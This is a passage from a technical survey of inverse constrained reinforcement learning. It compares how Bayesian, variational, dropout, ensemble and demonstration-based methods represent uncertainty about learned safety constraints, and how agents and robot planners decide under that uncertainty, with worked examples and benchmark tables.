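The most probable constraint is even less informative here. With a uniform prior and 30 cells about which the data give no evidence, about a billion constraints are tied as most probable, and the sampler returns whichever of them it happened to visit.

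The prior also affects the probabilities for cells that the data provide evidence about. In the shortcut example, a uniform prior gave x a probability of two thirds. With a prior of 0.1 per cell, the same detour gives x a probability of 0.53, because a ban on both cells is much less plausible than a ban on either one alone.

The acceptance step in Papadimitriou and Brown's algorithm compares only likelihoods, which implicitly assumes a flat prior over penalties of any size. If the penalties already put every pair of recordings in the right order, increasing them all in proportion improves the fit further, and a flat prior does not counteract this. The ranking can then show that the red region is worse than the orange one without determining whether its penalty is 100 or 10,000. A prior that favours moderate penalties would resolve this ambiguity, but only by assumption.

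Far from any data, a Gaussian process's predictions revert to its prior mean, so a negative prior mean treats places there as allowed by default and a positive one treats them as forbidden. The next table uses the single tight point again and shows, for three prior means, the probability that a place on the permitted side of the edge is allowed.

| Distance from the edge | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean +1 |
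|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.9997 | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| 1 metre | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 metres | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Half a metre from the edge, the three analysts would agree for most purposes. At 3 metres, the same recording would lead one to send the robot in and another to keep it out, and would leave the third undecided. Doubling the steepness of the gradient also raises the middle figure in the 1-metre row from 0.88 to 0.99 if the kernel stays the same. Fitting the kernel can compensate for a factor that all the tight points share, but not for factors that differ from point to point. The convention of setting every multiplier to 1 can therefore change the stated probability of being on the correct side of the edge, even though it does not rotate the edge.

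The choice of kernel builds in an assumption about the constraint's shape. Chou and colleagues used a kernel that favours smooth functions, and in the two-box test the learned surface rippled near the sharp edges of the boxes. The posterior mean also classified the interior of the learned box as safe. No demonstration can pass through a solid obstacle, so there were no data inside it, and the mean moved back across zero there.

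## What do neural-network methods measure when they report uncertainty?

In the motorway test bed, the agent observes 76 numbers at every time step. That is too many for a sampler that computes a policy for every candidate constraint, and probably too many for a Gaussian process with a realistic amount of data. Neural networks can handle inputs of that size, but they compute a distribution of some convenient shape instead of the posterior. Whether the width of that distribution can be interpreted like the width of a posterior depends on how the network was trained.

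### A distribution for every state and action

Liu, Luo and colleagues proposed variational ICRL along with their benchmark. The method uses the feasibility φ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 for how far action a is allowed in state s. A network takes in the state and action and outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over φ. The mean is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows as α + β grows. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.05. In principle, the distribution can represent the share of people who would call a lane change safe separately from the doubt about that share.

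To train the network, the researchers look for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[ log P(D | φ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards a good fit to the demonstrations, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the prior. If q could take any shape, maximising the objective would give the exact posterior, but in practice q is restricted and the approximation loses two things.

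One is the dependence between states. In the shortcut example, suppose that the data rule out an open shortcut and that q has to treat cells x and y as independent. Giving each cell its posterior mean of two thirds would leave some chance that the shortcut is open, and the first term makes the penalty for that infinite. The best q instead makes one cell certainly forbidden and the other forbidden with probability 1/2. Which cell is certainly forbidden depends on where training started. Beta distributions allow values between yes and no, but they also can't represent the dependence between states if each state and action has its own distribution.

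The other loss concerns the amount of data. In the exact formula, every new demonstration adds to the first term, while the second is counted only once, so the data gradually outweigh the prior. Liu, Luo and colleagues replace the second term with a sum over the state-action pairs in the data set, which makes the objective easy to train on small batches but also makes both terms grow together. Duplicating every demonstration would double the objective but leave its maximum in the same place. The objective as written therefore gives the same widths for five demonstrations as for five thousand with the same mix of behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues' criticism of posterior means also applies to the spread here.

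Researchers have studied the same problem in evidential deep learning, where a classifier outputs a distribution over its own class probabilities. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) derives what such a network's output converges to. With two classes, a flat prior and a penalty weight of 1, the output for an input that is safe 70 per cent of the time converges to Beta(1.7, 1.3), whose standard deviation is 0.25 regardless of the number of training examples. Exact Bayesian updating would give 0.13 after ten examples and 0.014 after a thousand. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Neither paper tests ICRL, whose likelihood is different, but the doubling argument doesn't depend on that difference.

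Variational ICRL still did fairly well in the benchmark. On the simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, its agents never broke the constraint, while the maximum-entropy method, which returns a single estimate, had a violation rate of 40 per cent. Variational ICRL also had the lower rate on a pendulum task where the forbidden side offers more reward (39 per cent compared with 73) and on a motorway task that requires keeping distance from other vehicles (31 per cent compared with 41). Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute these results to the learned distribution over constraints, because the agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from it.

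The low violation rates may instead come from excess caution, so they are weak evidence that the spread is right. In their grid-world test, on four maps of 7 by 7 cells, most of the methods, including variational ICRL, produced policies that matched the expert's, but the recovered constraints were usually larger than the true ones. When the researchers mixed violations into the demonstrations, the single-estimate maximum-entropy method held up best, although a distribution might be expected to help there.

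### Random costs and the worst runs

Xu and Liu's method, UAICRL, handles aleatoric uncertainty when it trains the policy and epistemic uncertainty when it infers the constraint (*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

For the aleatoric part, a network estimates the whole distribution of the total cost still to come from a state. If Z(s) is that random total, then

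Z(s) = C(s, A) + γ Z(S′),

where A is the random action, S′ the random next state, and the two sides are equal in distribution. The network represents the distribution by 64 quantiles. The constraint then applies to its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. Formally, CVaR is the largest value of E[ζZ] over all weights ζ that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. The maximum puts as much weight as it can on the costliest runs.

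Suppose one policy has a cost of 0.1 on every run, and another has a cost of 0 on 90 runs in 100 and 1 on the other ten. Both have a mean cost of 0.1. With α at 0.25, the first policy has a CVaR of 0.1 and the second a CVaR of 0.4, because ten of its worst 25 runs have a cost of 1. With α at 0.95, the second policy's CVaR is only 0.105. Xu and Liu used 0.25 for two of their five robots and 0.95 for the other three, so by the paper's formula those three were trained with something very close to the ordinary mean. Some authors count α from the other end, so that 0.95 refers to the worst 5 per cent of runs, but in the paper's formula it refers to the worst 95 per cent.

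Xu and Liu set the cost budget at 10⁻⁸, which is so small that limiting CVaR permits almost the same policies as limiting the mean. Costs are never negative, so CVaR can't exceed the mean divided by α. At α = 0.25, a policy with a mean cost below 10⁻⁸ would have a CVaR of at most 4 × 10⁻⁸. CVaR makes a difference during training, when the agent is still far from meeting either limit, because it raises the estimated cost of states that occasionally lead to high costs.

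Xu and Liu tested the effect of the environment's randomness alone by giving agents the true constraint. Agents trained with CVaR usually broke the constraint less often than agents trained with the mean, but they were sometimes too cautious to earn much reward. In a grid world, the CVaR agent kept farther from the forbidden cells in case a random move pushed it sideways.

None of this accounts for uncertainty about the constraint itself. If the constraint network wrongly assigns a cost of zero to a forbidden region, every run through the region has an estimated cost of zero, and the average estimated cost of the worst runs is also zero.

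### Disagreement between copies of a network

To measure epistemic uncertainty, UAICRL needs several versions of the constraint network, which it gets by dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, and each selection gives a slightly different copy. The copies stand in for samples from the posterior. For a trajectory τ with feasibility Φ (allowed or not), the measure is the mutual information between Φ and the network's parameters ω, which Xu and Liu estimate from M copies as

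I ≈ H[ average of P(Φ | τ, ωₘ) ] − average of H[ P(Φ | τ, ωₘ) ].

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the part that would remain if the right copy were known. With two copies, the formula works out like this:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Mutual information |
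|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same average prediction, 0.5. In the first, both copies predict 0.5, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the question itself. In the third, one copy predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, which gives a score of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The last row is worrying for safety because two copies that share a mistake get the same score as two copies that are right.

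Small disagreements between copies grow over a long trajectory because the model multiplies the feasibilities of the steps. If one copy gives every step a feasibility of 0.9999 and another gives every step 0.999, they hardly differ on any single step. But over the 1,000 steps of a half-cheetah run, the products are 0.90 and 0.37, and the mutual information is 0.24 bits.

A developer might want to check this number for each trajectory before deployment, whereas UAICRL minimises it during training. Xu and Liu argue that the first term doesn't depend on the parameters and falls to zero once the data set contains the trajectory and its label. They then add generated trajectories to the data, drop the first term, and keep the second as a bonus for high entropy in each copy.

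The bonus pushes copies that output 0 and 1 towards 0.5 each, so the mutual information in the table above falls from 1 bit to zero, even though no one has found out whether the trajectory is allowed. The uncertainty now appears in the column for inherent randomness instead of the column for disagreement, so it looks as though more data would not help. The agent may still behave cautiously, since a feasibility of 0.5 means a cost of 0.5, but a developer who used mutual information to choose the next demonstrations would pass over this trajectory.

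### Do generated trajectories add evidence?

UAICRL trains two generators, one on the expert's recordings and one on the trajectories of the agent in training. Each generator builds new trajectories step by step, choosing each action with probability proportional to a learned "flow" towards the end points of the trajectories it was trained on. UAICRL labels the first generator's trajectories as expert behaviour and the second's as behaviour the constraint should discourage, without checking either set against the true constraint.

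The generated trajectories G add no evidence about the constraint C beyond what the demonstrations D already provide. The generators learn from D and from a simulator that gives no constraint signal, so given D, G has the same probability under every candidate C. By Bayes' rule, P(C | D, G) = P(C | D), so adding G would not change an exact posterior.

A learner that counts G as fresh demonstrations does change its estimate. In the three-route example, three trips by B left the probability that C is off limits at 0.514. A generator trained on those trips would produce more trips by B. If it produced 160 and the learner counted them all, the probability would pass 0.95, even though the generated trips add no information about C.

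Generated trajectories can still improve the constraint because they add the assumption that paths resembling the expert's and ending in the same places are probably allowed. In one of Xu and Liu's grid worlds, the maximum-entropy method had marked some harmless cells as forbidden, and a generated path missing from the small set of demonstrations helped UAICRL correct this. The assumption was right in that case, but it could fail elsewhere. The generator is rewarded only at the end point, so its reward does not discourage a path through a forbidden cell that the experts had avoided. Such a path would then count as safe. In a simulator, one could easily measure the share of generated "expert" trajectories that break the true constraint, which would test the assumption far more directly than the agent's final score does.

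In Xu and Liu's ablations, which they present as training curves, removing the generated trajectories made agents clearly worse on the half-cheetah, the four-legged ant and the walker, but made little difference on the swimmer and the pendulum. Xu and Liu explain that a data set of fixed size covers less of a high-dimensional space, which leaves more gaps for the generated trajectories to fill. Versions without these trajectories, or without CVaR, still beat the other methods in most environments.

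### How well UAICRL performed

The main test used the five robots from the earlier benchmark, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to their movements. The baselines were a classifier trained to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's, an adversarial method that subtracts a penalty from the reward, the maximum-entropy method, and variational ICRL. Each cell gives the violation rate in per cent, then the reward collected before any violation, averaged over four training runs.

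| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Walker | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 69 / 333 | 31 / 595 | 0 / 222 | 89 / 92 | 91 / 0.16 |
| Adversarial | 29 / 577 | 29 / 388 | 0 / 56 | 92 / 65 | 87 / 0.06 |
| Maximum entropy | 67 / 343 | 52 / 965 | 0 / 167 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 0.14 |
| Variational ICRL | 57 / 615 | 37 / 642 | 0 / 92 | 88 / 106 | 91 / 0.14 |
| UAICRL | 7 / 1714 | 42 / 1314 | 0 / 400 | 86 / 177 | 52 / 0.26 |

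UAICRL collects the most reward on every robot, and on the half-cheetah it is also far safer than the other methods. But the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms other baselines" is too strong for constraint violations. On the ant, three of the four other methods broke the constraint less often than UAICRL, and on the swimmer every method failed most of the time. Xu and Liu say they deliberately controlled the noise and the number of demonstrations, with only ten for the half-cheetah, which partly explains why the other methods did so badly.

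Xu and Liu also used three grid worlds of 7 by 7 cells, in which a random action replaced the agent's own with a probability of 1 per cent per step. UAICRL's violation rates were 13, 9 and 34 per cent, against 35, 33 and 45 per cent for variational ICRL. Most of the violations in the third grid must come from the learned constraint or the policy rather than the random actions, because a route of ten moves has less than a one-in-ten chance of including one. When Xu and Liu cut the probability of a random action to 0.1 per cent, UAICRL's violation rate in that grid was still 38 per cent.

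UAICRL earned the highest reward in the motorway test that used the benchmark's speed limit and added noise to the controls. The adversarial method had the fewest violations but made little progress.

### Why the members of an ensemble can agree

A deep ensemble is the usual alternative to dropout. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes training several networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights and the order of the examples. The mutual-information formula stays the same, with ensemble members in place of dropout copies.

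*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the hope that ensemble members will converge to the same prediction where there are data and disagree elsewhere. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that epistemic uncertainty rose considerably on images far from the training set. But *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) found that a form of dropout gave very small epistemic uncertainty for most test points, even as they moved away from the training data. Ensembles did better, but every method in the comparison understated its errors on points far enough from the training data.

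Neither technique measures distance from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulation, makes this point and adds that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong. The training objective constrains the networks only on the data. Elsewhere, their outputs depend on the architecture and training procedure, which all the members share.

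*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests why larger networks may make this worse. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers and averaged their predictions in groups. As the groups grew, their averages disagreed less, even on kinds of images that none of the classifiers had trained on. Averaging normally has this effect. If independent predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 16 have a standard deviation of 0.05. Kirsch suspects that a wide network averages over its own units in a similar way, so an ensemble of wide networks is already an ensemble of ensembles. In networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. He accepts that other explanations could fit.

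In the digit experiment, uncertainty from wider networks distinguished digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, even though the uncertainty values and the gap between the two groups shrank. Ranking states by uncertainty may therefore still work when the values are far too small. A fixed threshold, such as stopping the agent above 0.1 bits, would be less reliable, because the same state could trigger it with a small network but not with a large one.

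Ensemble members can also agree where their errors are growing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for graph neural networks, where the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in agents that plan by predicting future states. When such an agent started from an unfamiliar state, its predicted trajectory tended to drift towards familiar states. Disagreement among five predictors fell while the gap between the predicted and real trajectories grew. The predictors forecast states, not costs, but a cost ensemble given those predicted states would also receive familiar inputs, so its members would probably disagree little.

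Ensemble members can also agree falsely about a learned constraint because they would usually share the same penalty on large constraints. Different constraints can fit the same demonstrations, as *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also stresses, and the shared penalty could lead every member to the same one. In the three-route example, each member could reasonably leave C open. The ensemble would then show no disagreement about the one route on which the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

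### Learned cost models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on safe reinforcement learning often uses ensembles of cost models, usually to make agents more cautious. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four networks to predict future cost and acts on the highest prediction. This protects against an underestimate by one network, but not if all four underestimate the cost. The paper calls the technique a "deployment-time heuristic", which seems fair.

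If an ensemble sampled a posterior well, adding members should gradually stabilise the results. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the number of cost models on a simulated navigation task with a CVaR constraint. Compared with the paper's main set-up, using eight models improved the method's results when the constraint covered the worst quarter of runs and worsened them when it covered the worst half. Some of this may be noise, because each setting had only four training runs.

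*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) penalizes a driving agent where five networks propose different actions. Each network learns to imitate an expert driver from a different random resample of the recordings. The measure of disagreement is aᵀΣa, where a is the agent's action and Σ is the covariance of the five proposals, so only disagreement in the direction of the action counts. If a is zero, meaning the car doesn't steer, accelerate or brake, the measured uncertainty is also zero, even if the five networks propose completely different actions and coasting straight ahead is unsafe.

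Some of this work assumes that a model's uncertainty estimates reliably cover its errors. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires such a calibrated model to extend its theory to learned costs. Other work avoids estimating how large the uncertainty is. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats the safety of states outside the demonstrations as uncertain and keeps the estimated value of actions there below that of demonstrated actions.

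On a small problem, an approximate posterior can be compared with a nearly exact one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for rewards, in a grid world with one tile of unknown reward and one demonstration. The distribution from its variational method matched a Markov chain Monte Carlo reference well. The same test would suit variational ICRL and UAICRL, since BICRL can supply the reference distribution on any grid small enough to sample. Running them on the same demonstrations, and then on twice as many, would show whether their spread shrinks when it should.

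## How should an agent act when it is unsure of the constraint?

In the three-route example, the probability that route C is off limits is 0.514 after the demonstrations. With B closed for roadworks and A almost certainly forbidden, the agent can take C for a reward of 4 or stay where it is and earn nothing. To choose between these options, the developers need a decision rule as well as the posterior, and different rules give different answers.

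Suppose a violation carries a penalty of D. Taking C is then worth 4 − 0.514D on average, so stopping is better once D exceeds about 7.8. The earlier break-even figure of 3.8 was for the net loss, which is the penalty minus the reward of 4 that the agent collects even on a forbidden route. A chance constraint sets a minimum probability of being safe, regardless of D. The strictest rule allows an action only if every constraint consistent with the data allows it.

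| Rule | Test for route C | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every consistent constraint | Two of the four candidates forbid C | Stop |
| Chance constraint at 95 per cent | C is allowed with probability 0.486 | Stop |
| Obey the most probable constraint | It forbids both A and C | Stop |
| Expected cost, D = 5 | 4 − 2.57 = 1.43 | Go |
| Expected cost, D = 1,000 | 4 − 514 = −510 | Stop |

An agent that obeys every constraint the data have not ruled out needs only a list of those constraints, not their probabilities, so a badly chosen prior does little harm as long as it includes the true constraint. But the agent then treats an unlikely constraint the same as a likely one. Even if the prior probability that C is off limits had been one in a million, three trips by B would not have ruled it out, and the agent would still stop.

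A chance constraint does use the probabilities, but it treats a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian alike unless the developers set a separate level for each. It also lets the agent take all the risk it is allowed for a trivial gain. Suppose one route is certainly safe and worth 8, while another is worth 8.01 and safe with probability 0.96. An agent with a 95 per cent safety requirement takes the riskier route. An agent that weighs expected cost would take the safe one even with D at 1, because the extra 0.01 of reward is less than the 0.04 of expected cost.

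If an agent minimizes expected cost, a large enough reward can justify any risk. If C were worth 400, the agent would take it unless a violation cost more than 778. A safety constraint is supposed to hold whatever the reward, so this rule doesn't fully treat it as a constraint. But an absolute constraint is hard to keep when every available action has some chance of being forbidden. One compromise is to cap the probability of a violation and weigh expected cost only among actions below the cap, so that no reward can justify a risk above it.

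If an agent obeys only the most probable constraint, its decision can depend on tiny differences in probability. Had the prior for C been 0.48 instead of 0.5, the most probable constraint would leave C open and the agent would go, whether D was 5 or 1,000.

Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest a better use of BICRL's posterior, robust policy optimisation, which chooses a policy that does well across many plausible constraints and not only under the most likely one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) develops such a method for uncertain rewards. It maximises a weighted sum of the average return and the conditional value at risk, which here is the average return over the worst part of the posterior, not over the unluckiest runs. For route C with D at 6, the average return is 0.92, so an agent that considered only the average would go. In the worst quarter of the posterior,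 C is always off limits and the return is −2. The agent therefore goes only if the average gets more than about 69 per cent of the weight. The developers choose that weight, so they can see how much caution they are asking for. The paper reports better overall performance than methods that plan only for the worst case or ignore risk, but its method assumes that someone has already computed the posterior.

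### Staying within the demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues apply the strictest rule in its most extreme form. Their safe set contains only mixtures of the demonstrated policies, which are safe under any constraint the demonstrators could have been obeying. In the three-route example, the set contains only B, so it is empty when B closes.

With more varied demonstrations, the set of policies treated as safe is large enough to be useful. Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) plots the average features of each demonstrated policy as a point, and the points span a solid with flat faces. Each face is a linear inequality, which CoCoRL turns into a cost with a budget. The agent can then maximise any new reward subject to these budgets. The number of faces need not match the number of true constraints. The solid also excludes many harmless policies, such as one that drives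 more slowly than every demonstrator when speed is one of the features.

The first tests of CoCoRL used 10 by 10 grids and limited how often the agent could visit ten of the cells. CoCoRL's policies were safe across 100 random seeds, including when the researchers changed the goals or removed the random movements present in training. None of the methods based on inferring rewards learned safe policies. An idealised imitator, which picked the best of the demonstrated policies, matched CoCoRL until the environment changed, then broke the limits. It failed because it repeated the same actions, which now led to different average features, while CoCoRL constrained the features themselves.

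In a simulated four-way intersection, the researchers trained on left and right turns and tested on going straight. In another test, they learned the constraints among defensive drivers and applied them among aggressive ones. Every policy the optimiser found inside the safe set was truly safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the agents also earned high returns. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the set, so the agent fell back on standing still before the intersection. The researchers relied on their own knowledge that this fallback was safe, not on the demonstrations.

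The guarantee also assumes that each policy's average features are known exactly, but a recording gives only a noisy sample of them. Lindner and colleagues derive how many recordings of each policy are enough to keep any violation within a chosen tolerance. With ten features, three constraints, 200 demonstrated policies, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 47,000 recordings per policy. Worst-case bounds are usually far higher than the number actually needed, but a human driver's journey provides only one recording.

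### Risk over a whole trajectory

A less strict rule requires a measure of risk. For a hard constraint, that should be the risk of a violation anywhere in the trajectory, because even one violation breaks the constraint.

Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps and the posterior gives each step a 99 per cent probability of being safe. If the risks are independent, the trajectory is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If every step depends on the same unknown obstacle, which either blocks the whole road or isn't there, the trajectory is safe with probability 99 per cent. If the agent knows that exactly one obstacle lies along the road, equally likely to be in any of its 100 cells, each cell is still 99 per cent safe but the trajectory is certain to hit the obstacle.

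A map of the probability that each state is forbidden would look the same in all three cases. With only this map, the developers would have to add up the risks of every step to be safe. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance that the whole trajectory is safe, they would have to require 99.99 per cent at every step, which would be much stricter than necessary if all the steps depended on one obstacle.

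Samples from the posterior avoid the problem because each sample is a complete constraint. The developers can draw 1,000 constraints, check the whole trajectory against each, and count how many it satisfies. The dependence between steps is already in the samples. (A clean result on 1,000 samples still leaves room for a risk of about 0.3 per cent, so very strict requirements need many more.)

The same dependence links separate trips. If 1,000 cars take route C, either all of them will break the constraint or none will, so a probability of 0.514 doesn't mean that about half will. A chance constraint on an unknown rule therefore limits the chance of being wrong on every trip at once, not the share of bad trips.

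### Planning over every constraint that fits

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, compute safety over whole trajectories in this way. They start from the problem that obeying every possible constraint often leaves a robot with no plan. In a cluttered home, for example, the demonstrations would have to touch every obstacle before the robot could be sure that any path was safe.

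They describe the unknown constraint by a list of numbers θ, such as the positions of the sides of a box-shaped obstacle. A value of θ is consistent if the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions under it, meaning that no small change would have shortened or otherwise improved a demonstrated path. An obstacle is inconsistent if it overlaps a demonstrated path or fails to explain a detour. To find all the consistent values, the algorithm searches for the largest box of θ values that are all consistent, removes it, and repeats until none remain. The researchers prove that, when the obstacles are unions of boxes, this search ends and finds every consistent value.

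The constraints consistent with the evidence divide states into three regions. States that all of them permit are guaranteed safe, states that all of them forbid are guaranteed unsafe, and the rest are in dispute. For example, suppose a drone must cross a wall of unknown height. One demonstrator flew round the end of the wall at 1 metre and brushed against it, so the wall is at least that high, and a sensor reading shows that 5 metres is clear. Flying over the wall below 1 metre is therefore unsafe, flying above 5 metres is safe, and the heights in between are in dispute.

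To get probabilities, Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal. The posterior then comes from removing the inconsistent constraints from the prior and scaling up the rest. If the prior is uniform, flying over the wall at 3 metres is safe with probability 0.5 and at 4.8 metres with probability 0.95. Every step of the crossing depends on the same top edge, so 0.95 is also the probability that the whole crossing is safe. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior proportional to the obstacle's size. For this wall, it would lower the two probabilities to 0.33 and 0.92, so the drone would have to fly at about 4.9 metres to be safe with probability 0.95.

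Under this likelihood, a hundred identical demonstrations carry no more information than one. Under the maximum-entropy model, by contrast, repeated trips by B slowly raised the probability that C was off limits. Equal likelihoods make the posterior easy to compute, but they discard evidence because they ignore that a demonstrator with many equally good ways round a small obstacle would be less likely to choose any particular one.

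The planner can use its belief about the constraint to minimise the trajectory's cost subject to a chance constraint, maximise the probability that the trajectory is safe, or minimise the cost divided by that probability. Under the third rule, a plan that costs 10 and is safe with probability 0.5 scores 20, while one that costs 15 and is safe with probability 0.95 scores 15.8, so the planner prefers the second. This ratio makes sense if a violation only wastes the attempt, as when a slow robot arm bumps into a shelf and tries again. It would be a poor rule for more serious violations, because the planner would prefer a plan that costs 1 and is safe with probability 0.1, which scores 10, to either of the others.

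For box-shaped obstacles and simple dynamics, the planner picks boxes of θ values, requires the trajectory to satisfy every constraint in them, and adds up their probability. The resulting plan meets the stated probability level under the belief, although a plan that does better on the task objective may exist. For more complicated problems, the planner draws a finite sample of constraints, and the guarantee no longer holds.

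As the robot moves, its sensors rule out more of the possible constraints. If the drone bumps into the wall at 3 metres, the top edge must lie between 3 and 5 metres, and the planner starts again from there. The planner can also prepare contingency plans for points where the robot might learn something. In the route example, this would mean driving to the entrance of C to read the sign. If the detour carried a penalty of 0.5, the trip would be worth 0.486 × 4 − 0.5, or about 1.4, which is better than both stopping and driving down C without reading the sign whenever the penalty for a violation is more than about 5.

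### What adaptive planning achieved

In the first of the main experiments, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. After one demonstration, seven numbers were still unknown, six for the obstacle and one for how hard the motors could work. No trajectory could satisfy every possible constraint within the 30-step time limit, so the strictest rule would have kept the quadrotor on the ground. The planner's trajectory climbed over every possible obstacle but risked overloading the motors.

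Chou and colleagues then drew true constraints at random from the belief and counted violations. Their policy averaged 0.54 violations per run. A planner that sampled constraints and enforced them one after another until no plan was left averaged 1.30, and an optimistic planner, which avoided only the region guaranteed to be unsafe, averaged 9.10. The first plan was safe with probability 0.69, and the four contingency plans with probabilities between 0.55 and 0.98. Together, these probabilities give an expected 0.53 violations per run, close to the observed 0.54.

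That agreement confirms the planner's arithmetic but not the belief, because the test constraints came from that belief. It also means that nearly a third of the runs began with a violation, which is how the robot found out that its first plan was wrong. A planner that looks for the safest available plan always returns one, even when a developer would rather the robot stayed put.

The arm experiment tested what happens when the assumed shape of the constraint is wrong. A simulated arm with seven joints was given two demonstrations and had to move from below a shelf to above it. On the way it hit a box that the model didn't include. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the algorithm added another box to its description and planned again. The arm reached its goal after turning its joints through a total of 8.19 radians. A planner without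 the demonstrations or the box description needed 18.24 radians and several more collisions, and an optimistic planner needed 143.31 radians. The total was 7.78 radians when the demonstrations were recorded from a person in virtual reality instead of being synthetic. The algorithm detected the wrong assumption only because a collision gave it evidence that contradicted every constraint it was considering.

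A third simulation sent a quadrotor through a maze. Five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but gave little information about their size, which left 30 unknown numbers. A planner that obeyed every possible constraint used control effort of 6.29, while the adaptive policy averaged 1.28. An optimistic planner that headed for the edge of the explored area averaged 5.51 because it kept trying a probable dead end.

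The maze is the strongest case for planning with probabilities, because the saving didn't come from accepting collisions. The quadrotor could detect obstacles within two metres, and the planner always left it room to brake when approaching a disputed region. The planner used the belief to choose which passages to try, and the sensor and brakes prevented collisions. This works for walls, but a laser scanner can't measure the gap that other drivers consider acceptable, and the robot may have no way to check a constraint of that kind before violating it.

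Computation time is another limit. Computing the belief and the plan for the maze took about a minute, and adding a scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds. But processing a single bump by the arm took 30 minutes, because the contact could have been at any of 300 points on the arm's surface. Preparing contingencies in advance avoids this delay only if the model includes everything the robot meets.

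### Caution without an explicit constraint

Training a policy to be cautious near unfamiliar states avoids the need to compute a belief about the constraint. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros object to methods that score a trajectory by multiplying the feasibilities of its steps. One step with a feasibility near zero brings the whole trajectory's score close to zero, so the agent gets no credit for returning to safety afterwards. That score is correct for a hard constraint, because the violation has happened, but it is less helpful as a training signal. Multiplying the feasibilities also treats the steps' risks as independent.

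Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations. In effect, each step then earns

p × (task reward) + (1 − p) × log p.

At p = 0.9, the agent keeps most of the task reward and the penalty is only 0.01. At p = 0.1, it keeps a tenth of the reward and pays about 2.1. A further term discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above what the demonstrator achieved from the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. Presumably this is a slip.)

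The researchers tested SafeQIL on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using 40 recordings of people steering with a keyboard for each task. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost. For the learned agents, both are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Reach goals | Circle in bounds | Press buttons | Push a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
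| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| Variational ICRL | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| No constraint | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by between 30 and 92 per cent compared with the unconstrained agent. On the button task it earned a reward of −3.8 where people earned 14.1, which is too low for a working policy, although Papadopoulos and Vouros describe its results there as the best trade-off. People finished every task without any safety cost, and the only learned agent to come close to that was variational ICRL on the circle task. When the researchers removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the cost on the first task fell from 34 to 29, though it varied more between runs. Three runs are too few to show that the limit helps.

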